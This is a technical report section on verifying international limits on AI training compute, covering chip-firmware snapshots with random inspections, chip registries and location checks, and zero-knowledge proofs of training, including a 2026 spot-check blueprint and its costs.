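An operator can't do much to avoid detection by changing how many chips a training run uses. At full speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,600 H100-days and produces about 1,160 snapshots, however many chips share the work. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the snapshots are spread over more chips. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, since the verifier has more rounds of inspection in which to find the snapshots.

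But the operator does gain by acting quickly. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days, while the design is meant to catch a run within a month of its end. By then the operator has the finished weights and may have copied them. Shavit points out that the verifier can look for a fraction of the forbidden amount of compute instead, but as the table shows, this requires many more inspections.

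Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders. The verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as a single pool. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This looks feasible, but catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

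### What it leaves alone and what it reveals

The design exempts home computers and gaming cards, which exchange data too slowly to be practical for training large models. An H100 can send 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, compared with 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Shavit accepts that people can do harm with small models trained on such cards, or with a copy of a large model that has already been trained. Policing this through hardware would mean surveillance of personal computers, which he rejects. If training large models over slow connections becomes practical, however, the exemption will become a loophole. Splitting a run among several data centres isn't a problem in itself, because the verifier samples individual chips rather than whole data centres.

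A second exemption is more awkward because data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise training. Until there is one, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware. The verifier could then conclude only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the operator allowed it to monitor. This gap is one reason for the interest in workload classification.

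The inspector sees serial numbers and hashes. The operator may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the verifier can choose which segments of training to rerun. The transcript includes a hash of every training item, and each hash must incorporate a secret random number so that the verifier can't check whether a particular book or web page was used. The weights, data and code go only to the trusted cluster, which would hold the secrets of every operator under inspection, at least briefly.

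### Whether the firmware can be trusted

Everything above assumes that the chips log what they should. A chip would have to refuse any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that take snapshots. The chip must also reject older signed versions, some of which log nothing. Otherwise, an operator might run one of those all year and update just before the inspection. Nvidia has used firmware in a similar way to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards.

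Many chips already sold lack these features. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible retrofit in which a separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip and saves the snapshots. Both would be sealed in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They expect development to take one to two years, and producing and fitting the devices to take another year. Someone would also have to find each chip and get physical access to it.

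Rival states have a harder problem, because firmware that can freeze a chip and copy its memory is close to what a government would fear from a foreign supplier. The American Bazaar reports that calls in the United States for security checks on exported chips led China's cyber regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors. A verifier, meanwhile, worries that the chipmaker and the operator might be working together to disable the logging. Shavit suggests open designs for the security components, which each side could examine. Each side would still have to check that the factory followed those designs.

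### The registry and the chips that are missing from it

A chip that isn't in the directory can never come up in the draw, so the sampling works only if the directory is complete.

A complete directory of new chips looks feasible. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make the necessary chips. Shavit proposes monitoring those factories and following each chip through cutting, packaging and sale. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The random inspections would also show whether the listed owners still had their chips. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. They are less sure about the millions of AI chips already in circulation, which, as far as they know, nobody has tracked centrally.

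US efforts to stop chip smuggling show how incomplete chip tracking is. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that there are at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips. If these were H100s running at half speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

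The main new tool is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that reports the identity and location of the company's GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program that reads data from their chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Newer chips can also sign a statement of their identity, but the H100's generation can't do so through this tool. TechInformed described an earlier version that estimated which country a chip was in from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds, including the signal's trip there and back, is at most about 200 kilometres away. An operator can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

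Such a check can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to distinguish nearby data centres. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. And if someone extracts a chip's secret key, a machine in the permitted place can answer the check for it while the real chip runs elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear how well the H100 protects its key, and allow at least two years for new chips with better security.

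On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no starting date and did not say what share of its chips this is. For comparison, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then.

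Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a version that did not make location-tracking technology compulsory (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill would now have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. The package had not yet become law, and even if it does, the bill will cover only exports and serve only the US government. A treaty directory would also have to list the chips inside the United States and those that other countries make for themselves, and give every party reason to believe the list.

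Checking known chips cannot reveal a data centre that a state has secretly built with chips missing from the directory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centres could make up for such gaps, because these sites are probably too easy to build and hide. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might find some of them, and searches may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. But 50,000 H100s at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours, and 5,000 would do so in under five days. Searches are therefore more useful against runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take even 50,000 H100s about a month and a half.

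## Zero-knowledge proofs of training: what has been built

Proof-of-learning and the weight-snapshot design both depend on a machine that reads the operator's weights, data and code, so the parties must trust whoever controls it. Zero-knowledge proofs would make that machine unnecessary. The operator trains the model on its own chips and then computes a proof, which the verifier can check without seeing the weights, data or code. Several research groups have built such systems, but producing a proof takes far longer than the computation it covers.

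### What a proof has to guarantee

The operator claims to know some secret data w for which a public function f gives a public result x. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, point out that f can be a whole training procedure. In that case w contains the training data and the weights, and x can be a commitment to the finished model. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, list three properties that a proof needs:

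- *Completeness*: an honest operator can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- *Soundness*: no operator can convince an honest verifier of a false statement.
- *Zero knowledge*: the messages reveal nothing except that the statement is true.

In practice, soundness leaves a tiny chance of error and usually assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the operator's computers. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by showing that a program without the secrets could write messages that nobody can tell apart from the real ones. They don't have to list everything a verifier might work out, which would be impossible, because a verifier that could have written such messages alone learns nothing by receiving them.

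### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a product without repeating it. Take two small matrices, with a semicolon between rows: A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]. The operator claims that A × B = C, where C = [19 22; 43 51]. The last number should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies it by both sides of the claim:

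- B × r = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)
- A × (B × r) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)
- C × r = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 51·3) = (104, 239)

Since 236 and 239 differ, the verifier rejects the claim. The check would miss this error only if the second number in r were 0. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, with each number in r drawn at random from all p values, any false product passes with a probability of at most 1/p. For matrices this small, the check takes more multiplications than computing the product (12 instead of 8), but for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it takes 300 million instead of a trillion.

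The verifier still has to read all three matrices, though, and in a neural network these include the secret weights. The *sumcheck protocol* removes that requirement. It lets a verifier confirm a long sum by looking up a single value at the end. Suppose a table contains the numbers 0, 2, 1 and 6, and the operator claims that they add up to 9. The formula g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy produces these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The exchange then runs as follows:

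1. The operator adds up g over both values of y and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which 5x + 2 is 22. The operator now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 22.
3. The operator sends g(4, y) = 14y + 4. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 4 and 18, which add up to 22.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, for which 14y + 4 is 46. It then looks up g(4, 3), which is indeed 46.

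An operator that claims a total of 10 must send a false formula in step 1, such as 6x + 2, which matches the true formula only at x = 0. For any other x, the operator must defend another false sum, which the last step will almost certainly expose. Real systems draw x and y from about 2²⁵⁵ possible values, so the operator has practically no chance of a lucky draw. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a table of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

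Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the sumcheck protocol applies to each layer of a network. The exchange about one layer ends with two values to look up, one from the layer's weights and one from its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the second value becomes the next claim to check, and the verifier works back from the network's output to its original input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites this layered structure as the reason many systems use sumcheck. The backward pass of training also consists mostly of matrix products, so the same method covers it.

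The operator keeps the looked-up weights secret by committing to the formula behind the table with a *polynomial commitment*. It can then prove the formula's value at one random point, such as g(4, 3), without revealing any item in the table, whereas with a Merkle tree it would reveal single items. The partial sums would still leak something about the table, so the operator masks them with random numbers. It can also derive the verifier's random choices by hashing the messages so far, which turns the exchange into one file that anyone can check later.

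### Lookup tables and whole numbers

Between matrix products, a network applies functions that additions and multiplications can't express directly. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the operator commit to two extra values for each input to ReLU: its absolute value m, and a sign s that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The input then equals m × (2s − 1) and the output equals m × s. For an input of −3, m is 3 and s is 0, so the formulas give −3 and 0. The operator must also prove that s is 0 or 1 and that m is not negative, because otherwise it could choose values that produce a false output.

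Language models also use exponentials, which most systems handle with a lookup table. Both parties hold a public table of permitted inputs and their outputs, and the operator proves that each of its secret input-output pairs appears in the table without revealing where. It first uses a random multiplier to combine each secret pair, and each table row, into one number. The verifier then picks a random number β, and the operator shows that the sum of 1/(β + s) over all secret pairs s equals the sum of 1/(β + t) over all table rows t, counting each row as often as the operator used it. If even one secret pair is missing from the table, the sums almost certainly differ. Sumcheck can verify both sums.

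A single table covering every input to an exponential would be far too long, so the operator splits the input into digits. For example, e^−3.47 equals e^−3 × e^−0.4 × e^−0.07, so three tables of ten rows can replace one table of a thousand. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five digits and tables of 65,536 rows.

These proof systems also have difficulty with fractions, because they calculate with whole numbers. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which store a few digits and an exponent, and proving all the shifting and rounding in floating-point arithmetic would take a great deal of computation. The operator therefore multiplies each number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, 0.7312 becomes 731 and −0.25 becomes −250. Their product, −182,750, includes the scale twice, so the operator divides by 1,000, rounds to −183, and proves that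 it rounded correctly.

The resulting proof applies only to the whole-number calculation. Ordinary training on GPUs would produce slightly different weights, and Jia and colleagues found that such differences grow until the models are practically unrelated. An operator that wants to prove its training this way therefore has to train in whole numbers, which frontier developers don't do.

### Kaizen and the cost of proving every step

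*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system designed to prove a whole training run, however many steps it has. The operator commits to the training data and to the starting weights W0. After the first step, it commits to the new weights W1 and computes a proof P1 that one correct step on the committed data leads from W0 to W1. The next proof, P2, shows that the step from W1 to W2 is correct and that P1 is valid. P3 likewise covers the third step and the validity of P2, and so on. After a million steps, the verifier needs only the last proof, because it also establishes that all the earlier ones are valid.

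The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and the verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps or the size of the dataset. But the operator needs about 15 minutes to prove each step, even for VGG-11, an image classifier with only 10 million weights, training on 16 images at a time. A GPU would probably perform such a step in a few milliseconds, so proving it takes a few hundred thousand times as long as running it.

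At that speed, proving a million steps would take about 28 years. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also tested a version that combines the proofs in a tree instead of a chain. This would let many machines share the work, but the total machine time would still be on this scale. Gensyn's OPEN-1B run had 80,957 steps. Proving that many steps of VGG-11 training would take 2.3 years, and each OPEN-1B step updated 160 times as many weights as a VGG-11 step and processed about five million tokens.

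Simpler models have a smaller overhead. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model, a basic statistical method, on 250,000 records with 1,024 features each. Training took two to three seconds and the proof took about an hour, well over a thousand times as long. Even for this simple model, they had to approximate its one non-linear function.

zkDL is much faster than Kaizen on a network of about the same size. Sun and colleagues report less than a second per step for eight layers, 10 million weights and 64 pictures at a time, so a million steps would take under 12 days. Part of the gain comes from running the proof on a GPU. Their treatment of ReLU also separates the layers from one another, so the operator can stack similar calculations from many layers and steps and prove them together instead of in order. The comparison flatters zkDL somewhat, because VGG-11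 reuses each weight at many positions in a picture and so does more arithmetic per weight. zkDL also requires the parties to agree on the number of steps beforehand, and its commitments grow with that number, roughly as the square root.

### One fine-tuning step on a large model

Liao and colleagues have applied these methods to models a thousand times larger, but only for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of further training. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to a large one. A large matrix with 5,000 rows and columns contains 25 million weights, while two narrow matrices of 5,000 by 8 contain 80,000 in total. In their system, which they later renamed VeriLoRA, the operator trains such a pair for one matrix in each layer.

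For OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, proving one training step on one text took 249 seconds on one A100 GPU. Computing the commitments took another 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. A modest fine-tuning run might have 1,000 steps with 64 texts each. At 249 seconds per text, the proofs would take one GPU about six months, not counting the commitments.

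The bigger problem for verifying a limit on training compute is that the proof doesn't cover how the original 13 billion weights were trained. An operator could have broken the limit while training those weights, then proved only a legal fine-tuning step. To cover the original training, the operator would have to prove updates to all 13 billion weights, over far more steps and text.

### Proving a model's score instead of its training

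Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the finished model instead of proving each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that a model is close to the best possible one for its data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of how well a language model scores on text that the verifier chooses.

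In zkLLMPoT, the verifier first chooses a measure, usually the model's loss, and decides which scores are acceptable. The verifier reveals the test text only after the operator has committed to the weights, so the operator can't train the model specifically on that text. The operator then runs the model once on the text and proves that the committed weights produce the reported score. This involves no backward pass or weight updates, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took.

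For 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes under half a second. A 13-billion-weight model needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations to read 512 tokens, which an A100 at half its peak speed completes in under a tenth of a second. The proof therefore takes about 1,500 times as long as the calculation. This overhead is far smaller than Kaizen's, but the task is also much easier.

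Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate timings of the main operations, rather than by timing a complete proof. They ran the operations on made-up numbers with the dimensions of real models. For some model sizes, they estimated the time for the non-linear functions from measurements at other sizes. The totals also leave out the commitment to the weights, which the operator has to make only once per model. It takes about three minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest.

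zkLLMPoT (zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models) can't show that a developer kept to a compute limit. Despite its name, it is a proof of testing, which Peng and colleagues distinguish from a proof of training. Two models can have the same test score even though one took ten times as much computation to train. An unusually good score might suggest a very large run, but an operator with an illegal model would commit to a weaker one.

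The method might still help with Choi and colleagues' memory test, which compares a model's loss on training texts with its loss on other texts. An operator could prove those losses without revealing the model's weights, although the verifier would see the sampled texts. For a model the size of GPT-2, a proof takes about 16 seconds. Testing 1% of the 8.8 billion tokens in their experiment at two checkpoints would take one GPU about two months. That is a lot of computation for such a small model, but it could be divided among many GPUs.

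### Proofs that allow for rounding

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of a proof system that tolerates rounding. The operator proves that its result is close to the exact answer, and both the operator and the verifier may round as they go. Such a system would spare developers from training in whole numbers.

The protocol has two thresholds for error. Suppose the exact answer is 10, the inner threshold is 0.001 and the outer one is 0.1. The verifier always accepts 10.0005 from an honest operator, and it almost certainly rejects 10.2 from anyone. It may accept or reject an answer whose error falls between the thresholds, such as 10.05.

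Ordinary sumcheck can't simply ignore small discrepancies. It works because a false formula rarely gives exactly the right value at a random point, but it can easily give nearly the right value. A dishonest operator could use the tolerance to shrink its error a little in each round until the final check no longer catches it. Bitan and colleagues had solved this for a single sumcheck. Das and colleagues extend the solution to calculations with many layers by working backwards from the input to set the tolerances. An error above the outer threshold then remains, with high probability, too large to pass at every later stage. They also take all random values from a circle in the complex numbers, where they can bound the errors.

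The result is a long way from a proof of GPU training. It covers only additions and multiplications, so non-linear functions would need separate treatment. The precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, whereas GPUs often train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. As in proof-of-learning, a dishonest operator could choose any result within the tolerance.

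### What stays secret and what stays unproven

These systems protect the weights and the training data very well. In zkLLMPoT, the random numbers mixed into each commitment hide the weights even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. The guarantee against cheating is weaker, since it assumes that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem. Someone with a large quantum computer could solve it and forge proofs, but still couldn't extract the weights from the commitments.

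Proofs of training usually do not hide the model's design. In zkDL, the parties agree on the network's structure, the number of steps, the learning rate and the method of updating the weights. In zkLLMPoT, the architecture is public. A verifier needs some of this information to calculate the training compute, but frontier developers guard such details almost as closely as the weights, and a rival government could learn a lot from them.

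The answers to a verifier's questions can also leak information. Liang and colleagues suggest using a model's loss on a particular text to judge whether the text was in its training data. A verifier allowed to ask about any text could use this to probe a secret dataset piece by piece, so the parties would have to agree in advance on the number and kind of questions.

A proof of every step, as in Kaizen, would let the verifier calculate the compute used in a declared run. The operator would also have to show that the starting weights came from a random seed, as in Shavit's design. But the proof would not show which chips did the work or when. An operator could therefore train a model elsewhere and present the proof to account for hours when its chips were doing something else.

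A zero-knowledge proof of training also couldn't reveal an undeclared run, because an operator will not submit a proof of one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding undeclared runs as a separate task from checking declared work. That task depends on how much computing power the verifier can monitor, which advances in cryptography will not increase.

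Proofs that require a lot of computation would make coverage harder, because the fastest systems produce them on GPUs. If proving a run of 10²⁴ FLOP took a thousand times as long as the run, the operator would need about 64,000 H100s for a year, and the verifier would have to make sure that these chips were computing proofs and not training another model. The blueprint in the next section reduces this computation by proving only a random sample of steps, in the GPU's own arithmetic.

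## A 2026 blueprint for zero-knowledge spot checks of a frontier training run

When Shavit designed his chip snapshots in 2023, he set zero-knowledge proofs aside because they could not efficiently handle long sequences of weight updates on models with billions of weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that the operator does not have to prove the whole sequence. The operator would train on its GPUs much as usual, publish hashes of intermediate results along the way, and then prove in zero knowledge only a few values that the verifier picks at random. This would give the verifier the spot checks of proof-of-learning without a trusted cluster that reads the operator's secrets.

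The design covers dense pre-training, the first long stage of training for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used a machine with eight GPUs to measure some of the overhead the design adds to training, but they have not yet measured the overhead of the proofs.

### One step of a run

Before training, the operator writes a *training specification*, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, how the machines exchange data, and the random seed that sets the order of the data. The operator keeps this file secret but hashes it, builds Merkle trees over the dataset and the starting weights, and publishes one hash that commits the operator to all three.

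At every step of training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer, including its input and output. The operator publishes these roots in a chain where each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The operator could still invent a consistent set of roots for a run that never took place, so the verifier also needs a network tap that the operator doesn't control, which hashes the traffic between machines.

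Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate a check with a network of two layers, each on its own machine. Machine 1 multiplies its input by its weights, replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function), and sends the result to machine 2. Suppose the verifier picks step 40,000 and one of the numbers machine 1 sent. The operator loads its stored weights for that step and repeats the step on its own GPUs. It finds that the number came from the input row (2, −1, 3) and the weight column (0.5, 1, 2), since 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6. It then proves five statements without disclosing any of these numbers:

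1. The row (2, −1, 3) is in the committed input for step 40,000.
2. The column (0.5, 1, 2) is in the committed weights.
3. Multiplying and adding them in the specified order gives 6, and 6 is at the right place in the committed output.
4. ReLU leaves 6 unchanged, and 6 is also in the committed result of that function.
5. The message that the tap hashed contains 6 at the position the specification gives.

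If machine 1 had used a weight of 3 instead of the committed 2, it would have sent 9, and the fifth statement would be false.

Other checks link the pieces together. The output root of one layer must equal the input root of the next, and the weights after a step must follow from the weights and gradients before it. The verifier commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the operator has closed its chain of roots. The seed determines the sample, so the operator cannot predict the sample and the verifier cannot change it afterwards.

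### Why a few values are enough

The proof comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. Here the program is a public checker. The GPUs have already run the training step, so the checker only tests the values they supply.

This checker would test the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, whereas Kaizen and the other systems use whole numbers. It would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and confirm that the chip rounded correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one multiplication and addition takes about 90 *constraints*, the elementary equations that make up a proof. The shortcut of checking a matrix product A × B = C by comparing A × (B × r) with C × r for a random vector r no longer works, because rounding makes the two results differ slightly even when C is correct.

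Without that shortcut, a complete proof of one step for a model with 405 billion weights would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. At the assumed speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about 170 years. The verifier therefore samples 4,605 entries from most of the matrix products and fewer from attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. If 1% of a product's entries are false, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is about 10⁻²⁰. The sampled proof needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which the same GPUs can process in about seven hours for about $14,000. Checking a single operation takes about 20 seconds and costs $12.

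These prices could be too low. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the floating-point work for one token in one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-weight model would take 33.87 hours, compared with 95 seconds in whole numbers. The floating-point figure is extrapolated from eight columns per matrix. Such a layer has just under 300 million weights, so the speed is about 2,400 multiplications a second, while the blueprint assumes about 11,000 per GPU. The hardware and circuits may differ, but the comparison suggests that the blueprint's speed is too high by only a single-digit factor.

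The size of a step matters more. The seven-hour figure assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their costs on a run with 100,000 steps and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That works out to about 156 million tokens per step. The verifier would have to pick a few of the roughly 76,000 sequences in a step, but each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all of them. A proof that covered a full step would cost far more than $14,000.

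### Three kinds of proof

The *genesis proof* comes at the start. After the operator publishes its commitment, the verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The operator trains for one step on those items and proves that the step followed the specification. Without this proof, nothing would show that the operator's software does what the specification describes.

*Step proofs* are the spot checks described above. The verifier can ask for many proofs of single operations, which take little compute, and a few proofs of whole steps, which take much more.

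*Ex-ante attestations* are promises that the operator publishes before training and has to keep throughout. It might promise to stay below a total amount of computation, to use no reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of texts that a public filter flags below some level. For a compute cap, each step proof includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + cost of step t, with F(t) ≤ the cap

In the example run, each step uses 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator could prove steps up to number 26,315, but no valid proof would exist for step 26,316.

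An operator that wants to exceed the cap has to understate something, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the main ways of doing so are easy to detect:

- If the model is wider than declared, its weight tree has the wrong shape, and opening a single weight can expose this.
- If it has more layers than declared, the gradients don't match and the machines exchange too much data.
- If the operator trains for extra steps, the tap counts more exchanges than the chain has entries.
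- If it uses α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the inputs catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a doubling, and 49 checks do the same for an extra 10%.

The 2026 blueprint estimates that enforcing a compute cap with zero-knowledge spot checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

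The list omits a simple way to cheat, which is starting from weights that are already heavily trained. The commitment fixes the starting weights but doesn't show where they came from, and the running total begins at zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to a later version. The obvious remedy is to derive the starting weights from a random seed, as Choi and colleagues do, but the proof system would have to reproduce the random-number generator exactly. The running total also omits computation outside the main run, such as generating synthetic data, which counts under the European rules.

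### What sampling can miss

Checking 1,000 sampled steps would miss a run with 1% false steps about 4 times in 100,000, but it would miss a single false step in a run of 100,000 steps 99% of the time. Missing one step hardly matters for a compute cap, because it is only 0.001% of the computation. It matters much more for a rule about content, since an operator might need only a few steps to train on forbidden data.

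Thorough sampling is also expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the price of 500 to 1,000 random challenges to full steps at $7 million to $14 million, up to 14% of a $100 million training budget. Their cost table instead assumes 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or a few layers, and ten checks of full steps, for a total of $326,000. If 1% of a run's steps are false, ten random full-step checks have less than a 10% chance of including a false one, so detection would depend mostly on the cheaper checks and the tap.

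Exact checks can also fail an honest operator. GPUs produce a wrong bit without reporting an error perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. A run of this size takes about ten million GPU-hours, so it would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, each of which looks just like tampering. If the verifier tolerates them, a dishonest operator can disguise small changes as hardware faults.

### What it would cost

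The estimates are for a run like Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with 8 H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software not yet optimised |
| 81 TB of storage for the weights of 100 steps | under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Genesis proof | under 0.01% | Estimate, with a small batch |
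| Step proofs | about 0.33% | Estimate |
| Total | about 2–10% | Mostly extrapolation |

Determinism, which the operator needs in order to repeat any step exactly, adds the most overhead. The overhead rose with sequence length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of it came from the backward pass through attention, which takes 23 to 82% longer in deterministic mode. The overhead could exceed 8.2% for models that train on longer sequences.

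The overhead is far smaller than in Gensyn's run because the blueprint requires identical results only on the same hardware with the same settings, so the operator can keep most of Nvidia's fast software. But the checker then has to reproduce how each type of GPU rounds. The estimate of 90 constraints assumes standard rounding and one long chain of additions, but chips differ in both. Badash and colleagues' reconstruction of Nvidia's matrix units would help with this.

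The measurements also covered only one way of dividing the work, in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Frontier runs usually also split individual matrix products among the GPUs in a machine, which then have to exchange results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that deterministic settings cut the bandwidth of this exchange by 64 to 89% for large messages. They think the slowdown could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, or much less if the chips can keep calculating during the exchange. They propose new software to avoid the loss.

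The hashing estimate also depends on new, optimised software that still needs testing on realistic training runs. A simpler routine adds 1.6 to 3.3%.

Storing the weights from the last 100 steps is cheap, but those steps cover little of the run. If 16,384 H100s work at half speed, each step in the example takes about 47 seconds, so the operator would overwrite its oldest weights after 78 minutes. Keeping the weights for every step would take 81 petabytes. Without that much storage, either the operator must be able to recreate old steps exactly from occasional checkpoints, or the verifier must sample each short window before the operator deletes it. The 81 terabytes for 100 steps cover only the weights. Adam, the usual method of updating them, keeps two running averages for each weight, which at 32 bits each would add about 324 terabytes.

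### What the verifier learns

The verifier never receives the weights, the training data or the intermediate results, and sees only a hash of the training specification. Hiding the specification is an advance on zkDL and zkLLMPoT, in which the model's design is public. It could also help enforce rules about training techniques, since an operator could keep its specification secret and still prove that it contains no reinforcement learning.

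The verifier still learns the number of training steps and the limits the operator has promised to keep, and it can infer the number of layers from the published roots. If it knows the total computation (C) and the number of tokens (D), it can also estimate the number of weights (P) from C ≈ 6 × P × D. The public checker rejects any operation outside its fixed set, so a developer that invented a new kind of layer would have to get it added to the public program, which would reveal the invention.

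The tap is a bigger risk, because it reads the traffic before hashing it. When GPUs fetch missing weights from other machines, the whole model crosses the network at every step. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't protect the operator if the verifier owns a device that can read this traffic, and in the strongest version of the design, the verifier owns the tap. The security analysis in the preprint's appendix assumes that the tap's secret key stays on the operator's side, hidden from the verifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how to prevent the operator from colluding with whoever runs the tap, and what happens if someone breaks into it. They also describe a version that uses programmable network cards already in some clusters, but then both sides have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

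### What the design does not cover

The tap gives the blueprint some of the coverage that other proofs of training lack. Machines can't exchange gradients for an undeclared run over tapped cables without being detected, because the traffic wouldn't match any declared step. But the tap doesn't capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. This gap hardly matters for the draft treaty's ceiling, which eight H100s at half speed would need eight years to reach. It matters more for the treaty's lower threshold, which they would reach in about four weeks.

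Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that confidential computing on the GPUs might hash the internal traffic, but they note that current versions lack the necessary interface and speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise describes most current implementations as unsuitable for training the largest models. The proposal also does not cover chips in places without taps.

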